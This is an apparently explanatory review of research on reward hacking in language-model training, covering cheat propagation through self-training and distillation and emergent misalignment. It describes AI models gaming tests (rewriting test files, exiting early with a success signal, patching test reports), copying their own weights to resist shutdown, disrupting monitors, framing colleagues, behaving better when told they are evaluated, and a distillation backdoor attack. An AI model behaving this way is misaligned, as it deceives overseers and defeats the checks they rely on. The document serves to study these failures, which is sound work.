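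Some tasks have an automatic check, which rewards results but is open to cheating. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, combine such a check with demonstrations in a method called VARL. One language model produces answers, while a second, the discriminator, learns to tell those answers from the demonstrations. The reward for an answer is

(1 if it passes the check, otherwise 0) × D,

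where D is the discriminator's probability that the answer is a demonstration. An answer must therefore pass and also resemble what the demonstrators did. The discriminator keeps training, so it can learn to recognise new tricks as they become common.

In a bug-fixing experiment, the prompt included an instruction to correct the code without rewriting it from scratch. A model trained only to pass the tests rewrote it anyway. VARL, which used human fixes, raised the share of correct fixes from 50% to 65% and kept the changes about as small as those of human programmers. The human fixes thus made the model follow an instruction that the tests did not enforce.

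Damani and colleagues also used Countdown-Code, a set of arithmetic puzzles in which the model can edit the file that tests its answer. They fine-tuned a small model on demonstrations from o4-mini, 10% of which cheated, and then continued with reinforcement learning. When they rewarded only passing the test, more than 96% of the outputs cheated, with or without a penalty for moving away from the fine-tuned model. With VARL, about 1% cheated, and the share of puzzles the model solved honestly rose from 20% to 60%. Cheating increased briefly around step 30 of training, then fell to almost zero. They suspect that the discriminator had learned to associate the trick with the model.

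They caution that VARL won't always prevent reward hacking, but say it can help when the demonstrations contain the desired behaviour. This is because the reward depends on how common each kind of output is in the demonstrations. An ideal discriminator gives an output the value ρ/(ρ + π), where ρ is how common that kind of output is among the demonstrations and π is how common it is among the model's passing answers. Here 10% of the demonstrations cheat, so if every passing answer cheats, a cheat earns 0.1/(0.1 + 1), or 0.09, while an honest solution would earn close to 1. This strong incentive to be honest weakens as cheating becomes rarer. If honest and cheating answers were equally likely to pass, the two rewards would be equal when 10% of the answers cheat. The measured cheating rate of 1% is lower than this calculation predicts. If 90% of the demonstrations cheated, the rewards would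 be equal at 90% cheating, and training would move the model towards that rate.

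## What happens when models train on outputs that include cheating?

VARL limited cheating because it compared the model's answers with demonstrations that were mostly honest. Developers often use only an automatic check to choose which outputs a model trains on. If cheats pass that check more easily than honest attempts, each round of training can make cheating more common.

### The self-training loop

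Self-training usually repeats four steps.

1. The model writes one or more answers to each problem in a set.
2. A check, such as a software test or a comparison with the known answer, shows which of them pass.
3. The developer fine-tunes the model on the answers that passed and discards the rest.
4. The new model answers the problems again.

Expert iteration, an early version of this loop, comes from game-playing programs of the late 2010s. A slow search found better moves than the program's neural network would have chosen, and the network then trained to imitate them. In 2022 the self-taught reasoner, or STaR, applied the loop to the reasoning that a language model writes before its answer. When the model could not solve a problem, STaR showed it the right answer and asked for reasoning that led there (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026, *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning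 Distillation in Large Language Models*).

A habit can spread unnoticed when a model's outputs are used as training data. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from*, training once rewarded a playful style, and some of the rewarded outputs mentioned goblins. The model began using the word more often, and its outputs then became fine-tuning data. A search of the data for a later model, GPT-5.5, found many examples containing "goblin" or "gremlin". This habit was harmless, but a cheat that earns a reward could spread in the same way.

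### How a check can favour cheats

Suppose a model cheats in 5% of its attempts. Cheats always pass the check, and honest attempts pass 30% of the time. Of 1,000 attempts, 50 cheats and 285 honest solutions pass, so cheats make up 15% of the data for the next round. Each round multiplies the odds of cheating, meaning the number of cheats per honest attempt, by 1/0.3. After n rounds the odds are

oₙ = o₀ (p_c / p_h)ⁿ,

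where p_c and p_h are the chances that a cheat and an honest attempt pass. The share of cheats goes from 5% to about 15%, 37% and 66% in three rounds.

This is an illustration, not an experimental result. It assumes that the developer trains on every passing answer and nothing else, that the model then cheats at exactly the rate found in that data, and that the two pass rates never change. In practice, honest attempts should pass more often as the model improves. If they passed 90% of the time from the start, cheating would take 28 rounds to reach half of all attempts.

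The average also hides differences between problems. With the same 5% of cheats, suppose honest attempts pass 90% of the time on easy problems and 5% of the time on hard ones. After one round, cheats make up 5.5% of the data on easy problems and 51% on hard ones, where the check has removed nearly all the honest attempts.

The reasoning in a transcript can be valuable even when the answer is wrong. *Hint Tuning* (2026) compared training on 1,000 reasoning transcripts with training on only the 421 that reached the right answer. Training on the full set gave higher scores on two mathematics competitions, 50.0% against 43.3% and 53.3% against 33.3%. The full set's larger size may explain part of the difference, but the filter had also removed mainly long, exploratory attempts at difficult problems.

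Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, give a general version of the selection arithmetic. They show that it follows the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. Let s be a score for some trait of an output, such as 1 for a cheat and 0 for an honest attempt, and let ω be the factor by which training changes that output's probability. The average level of the trait then changes by

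ΔT = Cov(ω, s),

the covariance of the two. In the example, ω is about 2.99 for cheats and 0.90 for honest attempts. The covariance is 0.10, which takes the share of cheats from 5% to 15%.

The equation applies to any trait that accompanies success, whether or not the reward measures it. Soubki and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt mentioned an answer that another person had suggested, and the model earned a reward only for the correct answer. When the suggestions were right at least half the time in training, the model followed almost every wrong suggestion in a later test. The check was perfectly accurate, but it still reinforced the shortcut because following a suggestion often led to the right answer.

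If no output shows a trait, the covariance is zero and selection cannot increase it. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) reports related results from a game in which a familiar key usually works but a hammer is sometimes the better choice. When 1 in 23 decisions in the models' earlier training data showed the switch to the hammer, the models learned to switch in nine of ten runs with one version of reinforcement learning. When the data showed it more rarely, reinforcement learning could make the models rely even more on the key. In one run, however, the model's probability of switching under one of the game's rules rose by 93 percentage points even though it never tried the hammer under that rule. Similarly, a cheat that succeeds on some tasks could spread to tasks where the model has never tried it.

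### Countdown-Code and its 15,599 transcripts

In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) tested whether a few cheats in a teacher's outputs are enough to start this process. Like Damani and colleagues, they used arithmetic puzzles in which the model must write an expression that uses each given number once and equals a target. For example, one puzzle gives 6, 83, 96 and 10 with a target of 57, and a solution is 83 − 96/6 − 10.

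The model receives two files. The first holds the numbers, the target and a blank for the expression, and the second holds the program that tests the answer. The model must return both files, so it can cheat by changing the target or by making the test approve everything. The researchers recorded a proxy reward, which is 1 if the returned test passes, and a true reward, which is 1 if the expression solves the original puzzle. An answer that earns only the proxy reward counts as a cheat. Training used the proxy reward and a small reward for correct formatting, but not the true reward.

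The prompt stated the rules of the puzzle but didn't forbid changing the test. It called for edited versions of both files and stated that the model would earn a reward only if the test passed. The official rule was therefore less explicit than in the tasks used by Zhong and colleagues, who instructed models to put the specification first.

OpenAI's o4-mini, the teacher model, wrote about 16,000 transcripts. Khalifa and colleagues kept only the 15,599 that passed the test, a filter developers commonly use. In about 1.2% of these, fewer than 200, the teacher had cheated by rewriting the test when it couldn't find a solution. The filter didn't remove these cheats, but it hardly raised their share either, since nearly all of the teacher's transcripts passed.

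The researchers first put eight models through reinforcement learning without showing them any transcripts. Two of them, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to cheat, and the other six got better at the puzzles without cheating. The researchers then fine-tuned those six on the transcripts and repeated the reinforcement learning. The table gives the outcomes for five of them.

| Model | Reinforcement learning alone | Fine-tuning on the transcripts, then reinforcement learning |
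|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Did not learn to cheat | 96.3% cheating in the final evaluation |
| Qwen3-8B | Did not learn to cheat | Peak of 80–90% during training |
| Qwen3-4B | Did not learn to cheat | Below 20% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Did not learn to cheat | Below 20% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Did not learn to cheat | Near zero |

Fine-tuning on any transcripts might have changed how the models responded to the reward, so this comparison alone does not show that the cheats were responsible. Khalifa and colleagues therefore removed the cheating transcripts and trained Qwen2.5-7B again. Its cheating stayed near zero throughout, which shows that the cheating transcripts were responsible in this model's case. It also solved about 78% of the puzzles, more than under any other method they tried.

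The same transcripts had almost no effect on Llama-3.1-8B, and the researchers can only suggest that differences in its earlier training explain this. The results also don't isolate the effect of size, because all the models with 7 or 8 billion parameters used LoRA, which saves compute by training a small add-on to the weights, while the smaller models had all their weights retrained.

### Does the share of cheats matter?

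In a further test, Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned three smaller models on sets of 2,000 transcripts, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were cheats. All three models started cheating earlier when the share of cheats was higher. Llama-3.2-3B eventually reached a cheating rate of about 80% with every share. With 5% cheats, Qwen2.5-3B levelled off at about 19% and Qwen2.5-Coder-3B at about 40%, while both reached between 45% and 52% with the two higher shares.

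The researchers conclude that the share of cheats drives the effect. But because the sets were the same size, a larger share also meant a larger number of cheats (100, 200 or 400). In the first experiment, Llama-3.2-3B cheated less than 20% of the time after fine-tuning on nearly 190 cheats among 15,599 transcripts. Here, it cheated about 80% of the time after fine-tuning on only 100 cheats among 2,000. This comparison supports the researchers' conclusion, but it is not conclusive, because the larger set also gave the model far more practice at solving puzzles.

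Training on honest transcripts may protect a model that would otherwise discover how to cheat. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct reached a cheating rate of about 60% through reinforcement learning alone, but a lower rate after fine-tuning on 2,000 transcripts, 100 of which contained cheating. If the two runs are comparable, the honest transcripts reduced cheating by more than the cheating ones increased it.

### What the students took from the teacher

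The teacher roughly followed the rule "solve the puzzle, and if that fails, rewrite the test". After fine-tuning alone, the students cheated on almost no puzzles, close to the rate in the transcripts. Reinforcement learning then removed the "if that fails" condition. Qwen2.5-7B cheated on 96% of the puzzles, although it could learn to solve about 78% of them when trained on clean data, so inability can explain only a small part of its cheating.

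The student also learned a specific way to cheat. In the final evaluation, Qwen2.5-7B cheated only by changing the test file, as the teacher had done. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had seen no transcripts, always cheated by changing the target. In the example above, it computed 96 + 83 + 6 − 10 = 175 and replaced the target of 57 with 175. The two models differ in size, which could explain some of the contrast, but copying is still the most likely explanation because the student used the same technique as the teacher.

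One published transcript suggests that the student also learned an excuse for cheating from its teacher. On the same puzzle, Qwen2.5-7B wrote that an "exhaustive search of simple combos" had failed, so it would override the test. It had tried only a few combinations, and a solution exists. This explanation may often have been true in the teacher's transcripts. It will often be false when a model cheats on nearly every puzzle and keeps giving it, but a single transcript cannot show how often.

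Khalifa and colleagues then gave three of the models ordinary programming problems. The models could see up to three of the tests for each problem. Another language model judged whether a program that passed these visible tests had cheated, for instance by listing their expected outputs. One program for adding up squares returned 6 for the list 1, 2, 3 and 14 for the list 1, 4, 9, which were the lists in the visible tests, and 0 for everything else.

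On HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, the share of cheats among programs that passed the visible tests rose from 4% before training to 41% after fine-tuning and reinforcement learning for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, and from 3% to 38% for Qwen2.5-7B. For Qwen3-8B, the share was 3% after fine-tuning and 17% after reinforcement learning. On harder problems from the site LeetCode, the final rates were between 10% and 14%. The judge agreed moderately to substantially with human reviewers, so the exact figures are uncertain, but occasional misjudgements can't explain such large increases on HumanEval.

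The models cheated on these problems by a different method from the one they had practised. Khalifa and colleagues conclude that the models had learned a general disposition to exploit the reward. The evidence supports a somewhat narrower claim, because HumanEval used a very similar prompt, again with two files and a reward for passing the test. The models may have learned only the broad rule "make the test pass" for programming tasks. Separate experiments are needed to test whether such training also leads to misconduct outside programming.

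Penalizing cheating in the reward reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it. In some runs, the researchers deducted between 0.25 and 0.75 points for each cheat, which a program can find on the puzzles just by detecting edits to the files. Larger deductions worked better, and the models could still improve at solving honestly. They also lowered Qwen2.5-7B's cheating on HumanEval from 38% to as little as 15%, still five times its rate before training.

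### What a teacher adds

A model that trains on its own outputs can amplify only what it already does at least occasionally, but a teacher can introduce new behavior. Six of the eight models in Countdown-Code didn't find a way to exploit the reward on their own, so self-training would have had little cheating to select from. Qwen2.5-7B learned to exploit the reward from the teacher's transcripts.

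A teacher also passes on skill, which works against cheating. In the arithmetic above, cheating spreads because honest attempts usually fail. If the student learns to solve most problems honestly, cheating has less of an advantage. A good teacher that seldom cheats may therefore make cheating possible for the student while reducing that advantage.

Distillation can also convey more than the text of an answer. In soft distillation, the student learns the probabilities the teacher gives to every possible next token, including tokens the teacher did not write. Some traits can pass to a student through data that shows no visible sign of them, which researchers call subliminal learning.

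Ordinary safety tests may miss what a student model has picked up from its teacher. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) describes an attack in which researchers gave a teacher model a backdoor, meaning harmful behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger. A clean student trained to match this teacher on prompts with the trigger acquired the backdoor. It also became better at refusing harmful requests without the trigger, so a test without it would have shown an improvement. The attack required both a compromised teacher and poisoned prompts, so it provides little evidence about how often a backdoor would arise by accident.

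### Worse answers without a new norm

A student model can also get worse by copying its teacher's errors too closely. Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025), in *On Teacher Hacking in Language Model Distillation*, call this teacher hacking, by analogy with reward hacking. To measure it, they used three language models: an oracle that represented correct behaviour, a teacher that learned from the oracle's outputs, and a student that learned from the teacher. In one experiment the models summarised news articles. The researchers tracked how far the student's probabilities were from the teacher's, which training was meant to reduce, and from the oracle's, which showed how close the student was to correct behaviour.

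When the student trained repeatedly on one fixed set of the teacher's outputs, it kept getting closer to the teacher, but its distance from the oracle shrank at first and then grew. One to three passes through the data did no harm, but training for up to 50 passes did. The effect disappeared when the teacher or the student generated fresh outputs during training. It was stronger with a fifth of the prompts and five responses to each, and weaker with all the prompts and additional responses.

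*Trajectory Learnability for Offline On-Policy Distillation with Imperfect Teachers* (2026) also notes that reusing stored data makes a teacher's mistakes persistent, but that some of a teacher's guidance on a problem can still be useful even when the teacher fails to solve it. Its method gives more weight to material the student can learn from, and improved results in mathematics and programming by up to 2.7 percentage points.

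Fresh outputs from the teacher would not have solved the problem in Countdown-Code. They fix teacher hacking because the student no longer trains repeatedly on the chance quirks of one sample. But a teacher that rewrites tests in 1.2% of its transcripts will do so in about 1.2% of any new batch, so the student would learn the same habit from more varied examples. Fresh outputs bring the student closer to the teacher as a whole, including any misconduct that the teacher commits regularly.

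Repeated self-training can degrade a model even when none of the outputs involve cheating. Each round uses a limited sample of the previous model's outputs, and that sample can miss rare kinds of output by chance. If one output in 1,000 has some feature, a sample of 1,000 will contain no example of it 37% of the time. A model that trains only on that sample may lose the feature for good. Over many rounds, the outputs become less varied and errors build up, which is called model collapse. Keeping some of the original human data in every round counteracts it.

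This random loss affects cheats and honest work alike. If a developer kept all outputs without checking them, a 5% share of cheats would stay at 5% on average, though it could drift up or down. If the developer used a check that cheats passed more easily than honest work, the share would grow steadily.

Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B solved fewer puzzles as they began to cheat. Khalifa and colleagues call this unlearning, but the true reward counts only the solutions that a model submits, so the models may have kept the skill and stopped using it. Giving them the same puzzles with a test file they can't edit would help settle whether they kept it. A model that had lost the skill would still fail, while one that had only stopped using it might solve the puzzles again.

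### Reasoning written to fit the answer

When a model fails to solve a problem, STaR gives it the correct answer and has it write reasoning that leads there. This creates a less obvious kind of bad record, in which the answer is correct but the reasoning only appears to have produced it. A police officer who decides to stop someone and thinks of the grounds afterwards leaves a similar record.

Lee and colleagues tested what a model learns from such reasoning. They had Qwen3-8B solve the same 935 mathematics problems under two conditions, first with only the problem, and then with the answer as well and an instruction to write reasoning that arrived at it. They kept only reasoning that ended in the correct answer and fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on the reasoning from each condition.

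| Test | Trained on reasoning written without the answer | Trained on reasoning written with the answer |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (competition problems) | 95.1% | 78.9% |
| AIME 2024–2025 (harder competition problems) | 71.7% | 44.4% |

Before fine-tuning, the model scored 95.2% on MATH-500, so training on the second set lowered its score substantially, while training on the first did not. The reasoning in the second set was shorter, but the model still scored 95.0% when trained on a version of the first set shortened to match. On two multiple-choice tests, which require less step-by-step work, the researchers found no clear difference.

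The researchers also ran the comparison on code. The model solved 379 programming problems both with and without seeing a reference solution, and they kept only the programs that passed their tests. A copy of the model trained on the solutions written without the reference scored 68.3% on the programming benchmark MBPP+, while a copy trained on those written with it scored 58.8%.

Most of the harm came from the instruction to reach the answer. When the model saw the answer with a more neutral instruction, it lost about one point on MATH-500 instead of 16.2. When it was told to derive the result first and state it only at the end, it lost 4.3 points.

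The answer appeared in the first fifth of the reasoning in 47% of the transcripts written under the original instruction, compared with 27% of those written without it. Lee and colleagues trained a model on only these early-answer transcripts, and it scored 64.2%. They then deleted the line in each transcript where the answer first appeared and trained again. The score rose to 88.8%, most of the way to the 94.0% that a model reached with honest reasoning about the same problems.

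The student acquired some of the habit. On new problems, where it had no answer to work from, its eventual answer appeared in the first fifth of its reasoning in 49% of cases, compared with 37% for the student trained on honest reasoning. The evidence for this transfer is much weaker than the evidence for the damage to accuracy, because the student's reasoning was also longer, so the first fifth covered more text. When the researchers compared equal amounts of text on problems that both students had solved, the gap shrank to between 2 and 4 percentage points.

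STaR uses reasoning written with the answer in view only for problems that the model failed. In a replica of that method, such reasoning made up 46% of the training data and lowered the MATH-500 score from 95.2% to 91.2%, even though the added examples covered problems the model couldn't solve and had all passed the check.

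## Does learning to cheat at one task make a model worse in general?

After learning to cheat on the Countdown-Code puzzles, Qwen2.5-7B also cheated on ordinary programming problems, but those had tests to pass as well. A disposition to break rules would also show up where there is no test, such as when a user asks how to make money quickly. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour leads to many other kinds. Several groups have produced it by training models on flawed code and bad advice. Results for cheating on tests range from strong misalignment to none.

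### Insecure code, with and without an excuse

Betley and colleagues first reported the effect in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned models on requests for Python code paired with answers that contained security holes. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026), which reuses the data, reports 6,000 insecure answers and 6,000 secure ones for comparison. It classifies the insecure answers as covert, unlike openly harmful advice. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the models trained on insecure code wrote more of it and also gave toxic answers to general questions. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, and training on the secure answers did not produce it.

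Betley and colleagues also trained models on insecure code that the user had requested for a lesson. This didn't make the models malicious either, so security holes alone don't have that effect. In the main experiment's training data, the assistant gave insecure code to a user who wanted working code, while here it did what the user asked. The models must have told the two cases apart by the request, using what they had already learned about people who slip flaws into other people's software.

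In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the result in GPT-4o and extended it to bad advice. For each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, they generated 6,000 questions with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. They tested the trained models on 44 prompts and counted an answer as misaligned only if it showed an intent to harm or control people, or promoted something illegal or unethical. Models trained on either kind of wrong answer became misaligned, unlike those trained on correct answers. For example, after training on bad car advice, GPT-4o suggested a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme when asked for quick ways to make money.

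Training data that is only partly bad can also cause misalignment. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad examples in datasets of 6,000, subtly wrong health advice caused misalignment once it made up 25% of the data. Insecure code had a mild effect at 75%.

Records of real human work had much less effect. The same researchers trained GPT-4o on 6,000 vulnerable functions that programmers had written for public software projects, and on poor human answers to mathematics questions. Misaligned answers stayed below 1% as long as the model remained coherent. The programmers probably introduced most of the flaws by accident, whereas those in the synthetic data were deliberate. The functions also came without the surrounding code, and GPT-4o wrote the requests afterwards, so the data contained few clues about whether anyone had broken a rule. The result is therefore reassuring about careless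 work but is weak evidence about records of deliberate misconduct.

### Cheats that harm nobody

Insecure code and bad medical advice can hurt people. In *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), Taylor, Chua and colleagues asked whether training a model on harmless cheating would also make it behave worse in general. They built 1,073 short dialogues covering 35 kinds of low-stakes task, such as writing a poem, an email or a simple function. In each one, the user explains how they will judge the result, for example by counting polite phrases, and the assistant writes something poor that scores well. GPT-4o generated the dialogues, and a filter removed any in which the assistant lied or gave dangerous advice.

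The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B on this set. The models learned to cheat on new tasks and preferred graders who knew less about the subject. When asked to write their own reward function, they wrote one that gave the maximum score. In a chess game that could be won by tampering with the software, the trained model tried to tamper 94% of the time. But when the prompt explicitly told it to hack the game, it succeeded only 8% of the time, down from 27% before training. A control model trained on honest dialogues showed a similar decline, which suggests that training on short exchanges had weakened the skills needed for a long task.

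GPT-4.1 also became misaligned in ways unrelated to scores. It wrote a fantasy about a dictatorship, encouraged a user to poison her husband and tried to copy its own weights when told that it would be shut down. It generally gave such answers less often than models trained on insecure code or harmful medical advice, but it was more likely to try to copy itself. All four models learned to cheat more widely, but only some became broadly misaligned.

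Taylor and colleagues then tested which part of the data was responsible. GPT-4.1 did not become broadly misaligned when they trained it only on the coding tasks, but it did when the data also included examples such as poems written to please a grader, even if they mixed in many honest dialogues.

Wang and colleagues also found no open malice in models that had learned to cheat at coding. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programs that got past their tests by changing the tests, skipping them or listing the expected answers. They also examined a version of OpenAI's o3-mini that had learned during reinforcement learning to cheat on about 80% of programming tasks. Both models scored 0% on the main misalignment test. But both gave confident answers to questions that required tools they didn't have more often than honest versions did, and were more willing to remove safety checks when this made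 a system more efficient.

Cheating thus spread beyond code in these models, which also tended to deceive and to weaken oversight. Tests for cruelty or a wish to rule the world don't detect this, so whether a study reports a broader disposition to misbehave depends partly on which kind of misconduct it measures.

### Cheating learned by trial and error

In November 2025 Anthropic published a more realistic experiment than fine-tuning on invented dialogues. Its models learned to cheat during reinforcement learning on the coding tasks it uses to train its products. According to the summaries in two later replications, these models became misaligned in unrelated situations. They pretended to share their developers' aims, cooperated with malicious users and sabotaged work, consistently across the tests. The tasks, training software and models are not public, so others could not directly check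 whether the result holds elsewhere.

Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute rebuilt the experiment with public tools in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (March 2026). They used four models: Olmo 3 with 7 and 32 billion parameters, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS with 20 and 120 billion. The tasks were competition programming problems so hard that a strong model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, solved only about 5% of them. Three cheats from Anthropic's study worked on every problem. A program could return an object that counts as equal to anything, exit with a success signal before the tests ran, or change the test report to show a pass.

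In one version of the experiment, the prompt included a description of the cheats and an instruction not to use them. All four models learned to use them anyway. In another version, the prompt didn't mention the cheats, but the models had first trained on about 70,000 invented articles and reports describing them. Both Olmo models learned to cheat in this version, but neither GPT-OSS model did. A configuration mistake produced a third version, which combined the documents with the prompt describing the cheats.

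The table gives misalignment rates for some of the models that learned to cheat. The researchers singled out some runs as the most misaligned, including those that used only a prompt.

| Version | Model | Framing a colleague | Disrupting a monitor | Betley and colleagues' questions | Questions about alignment | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Olmo 7B | 18% | 1% | 2.1% | 3.0% | 4.0% |
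| Prompt | Olmo 32B | 27% | 7% | 1.2% | 3.0% | 6.4% |
| Prompt | GPT-OSS 20B | 4% | 18% | 1.3% | 1.0% | 4.1% |
| Documents | Olmo 7B | 65% | 4% | 2.5% | 5.5% | 12.8% |
| Documents | Olmo 32B | 25% | 9% | 2.1% | 1.5% | 6.3% |
| Both | Olmo 7B | 71% | 3% | 4.4% | 10.5% | 14.8% |
| Both | GPT-OSS 20B | 0% | 14% | 0% | 0% | 2.3% |

Most of the misalignment came from the tests of whether a model would frame a colleague or disrupt a system that monitors it. The overall scores don't show this because they average across tests. They also equal the sum of the four rates divided by six, as they would if two more tests had found no misalignment. Dividing by four would raise the highest score from 14.8% to 22%.

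To isolate the effect of cheating, Golechha and colleagues ran the same training with the cheats disabled. Compared with this baseline, Olmo 32B was significantly more misaligned after training on the documents and learning to cheat. The result for Olmo 7B is less certain because its baseline also became more misaligned. They also fine-tuned Olmo 32B on insecure code, which raised its overall score by only about 4 points. Compared with that, the effect of cheating in reinforcement learning was not unusually weak for this model.

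Yudelson and Ivanov, in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* (2026), found even less misalignment. They trained GPT-OSS 120B and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 on a wide range of programming tasks that the models could cheat on. The models discovered how without documents or hints. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning before cheating. On tasks whose tests it couldn't overwrite, it learned to replace the program that runs commands with a dummy that always reports success.

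Both models also cheated more on tasks they had not trained on, including the dialogues of Taylor and colleagues, the contradictory tests of Zhong and colleagues, and a chess game. But they often tried one trick and gave up, even when a little exploration would have revealed another. They cheated most on software tasks.

Almost nothing else changed. Misaligned answers to the questions from Betley and colleagues stayed at around 1%. On the six tests from Anthropic's study, both models scored about zero, except that Kimi sometimes disrupted a monitor, which it had also done before training. Partway through training, Yudelson and Ivanov tried to induce misalignment by adding a prompt that called cheating a clear sign of a broken, misaligned model. Cheating dropped briefly and then recovered, and results on the misalignment tests barely changed.

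| | Anthropic | Golechha and colleagues | Yudelson and Ivanov |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Claude | Olmo 7B and 32B, GPT-OSS 20B and 120B | Kimi K2.5, GPT-OSS 120B |
| How the models learned of the cheats | Documents or a prompt | Documents, a prompt or both | By trial and error |
| Variety of cheats | Three | The same three | Many |
| Broad misalignment | Strong on all tests | Uneven, with overall scores of about 2–15% | About zero |

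The two replications agree on GPT-OSS 120B, the only model both tested. In the UK study, it hardly became more misaligned when the prompt described the cheats, and its score fell when documents and prompt were combined. Much of the apparent disagreement therefore comes from the Olmo models, which Yudelson and Ivanov did not test.

### Why the results differ

The most obvious explanation is that imitating misconduct changes a model more than discovering it by trial and error does. Yudelson and Ivanov found that both of their models became broadly misaligned when fine-tuned on examples like those of Betley and colleagues, but not when they learned to cheat by trial and error. In fine-tuning, every word of an example affects the weights, including anything that suggests a malicious author, whereas reinforcement learning trains the model on text it wrote itself, using only a score.

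However, the models in this comparison differ in both method and misconduct, since one set trained on insecure code and the other learned to cheat on tests. Wang and colleagues provide evidence on each separately. When they used reinforcement learning to reward o3-mini for insecure code or bad advice, it became misaligned without being shown any examples. When models learned to cheat on tests, neither fine-tuning nor reinforcement learning made them openly malicious. The kind of misconduct appears to matter more than the method, at least for OpenAI's models. A cleaner test would fine-tune a fresh copy of GPT-OSS on the cheating transcripts that Yudelson and Ivanov's version produced.

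Reinforcement learning also seems to depend more than fine-tuning does on what the model was like beforehand. Wang and colleagues found that when they rewarded bad answers, a version of o3-mini without safety training became much more misaligned than the standard version. In the corresponding fine-tuning experiments with GPT-4o, safety training made no meaningful difference. This fits the selection arithmetic of Soubki and colleagues, since reinforcement learning can only reward malicious answers if the model writes some.

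The same idea could explain the differences among the cheating experiments. The Olmo models had received only basic instruction training before they learned to cheat. According to Golechha and colleagues, the document version of Anthropic's experiment started similarly early, with a pretrained model given a short warm-up on coding transcripts. GPT-OSS and Kimi had already been through their developers' full training. The models whose character was least developed changed the most. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, and GPT-OSS 20B is a partial exception because it disrupted the monitor in up to 18% of cases.

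Yudelson and Ivanov suggest that reading documents about cheating might lead a model to treat cheating as a single trait, linked to scheming and malice. A model that discovers the same tricks by itself may learn them only as useful techniques. In the UK replication, training on the documents alone raised the misalignment scores of Olmo 32B and GPT-OSS 120B, before either model had practised cheating. But the documents are not necessary, because Anthropic, the UK team and another open-source replication, *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), also found misalignment when they only described the cheats in the prompt.

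The prompt may have the same effect as the documents, since both name the cheats and present them as cheats. Yudelson and Ivanov's stern prompt is only weak evidence against this, because they introduced it after the models were already cheating routinely, and the models' reasoning never mentioned it. A better test would use that prompt from the first step.

**The variety of cheats.** Golechha and colleagues suspect that a model with only three cheats to learn will memorise them, and that a larger variety would force it to learn a general inclination to cheat. Yudelson and Ivanov used more cheats and saw less misalignment. They consider the opposite hypothesis, that a model taught a few cheats comes to see itself as a cheater, while one taught many learns a set of techniques. Neither hypothesis explains why Anthropic found strong misalignment and the UK team only some, because both used the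 same three cheats. The variety of tasks mattered in School of Reward Hacks, where GPT-4.1 became misaligned only if the tasks went beyond programming. Yudelson and Ivanov varied the cheats widely but trained almost entirely on software tasks.

The evidence on the effect of model size is mixed. Olmo 32B was more misaligned than Olmo 7B when the prompt described the cheats, but less misaligned when the knowledge came from documents. GPT-OSS 120B changed less than the smaller GPT-OSS model. Kimi K2.5, which is much larger than all of these, scored about zero. Golechha and colleagues leave open whether models above 500 billion parameters would show a more consistent effect, but Kimi's result gives no reason to expect that size alone produces it.

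**The penalty for drifting.** Developers often add a term to reinforcement learning that keeps the model close to its original version. Training then maximises

average reward − β × D(π ‖ π₀),

where π is the model, π₀ is the original, D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them and β sets the strength of the penalty. Golechha and colleagues noticed that with β at 0.02, the models cheated while their reasoning still described an honest attempt. Without the penalty, the reasoning discussed the cheat openly, and the models seemed more misaligned. A possible reason is that the penalty makes it costly to write unusual reasoning, but a short trick at the end changes little.

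Their own figures give this explanation limited support. With a prompt describing the cheats, Olmo 7B scored 4.0% without the penalty and 4.3% with it. In a comparison using different hints, Olmo 32B scored 8.6% without the penalty and 4.4% with a stronger penalty. The researchers present the link as a hypothesis based on a few runs. This hypothesis cannot explain Yudelson and Ivanov's result, because they used no penalty.

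The tests may also miss part of the effect. When Golechha and colleagues told a misaligned Olmo 32B that it was being evaluated, it misbehaved less. This reduced misbehavior more than telling it to act ethically did, though the samples were small. Researchers may also be less likely to publish failed attempts. One reader commented under Yudelson and Ivanov's post that several private attempts to cause broad misalignment this way had failed and were never published.

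### From cheating to seeking reward

A model could learn a general disposition to work out what a grader checks and then satisfy those checks on any task, without any malice. This disposition would lead it to do honest work when the grader is reliable and to cheat when it isn't.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) sets out a mathematical framework for why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, with the same amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as seeking reward. Suppose a developer has enough computation for 10,000 practice attempts, split evenly between kinds of task. A trick that works on only one kind can be practised in up to 1,000 attempts if there are 10 kinds, but in only 10 attempts if there are 1,000. Working out what the grader rewards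 can be practised in all 10,000 attempts in both cases, so greater variety gives it a larger advantage.

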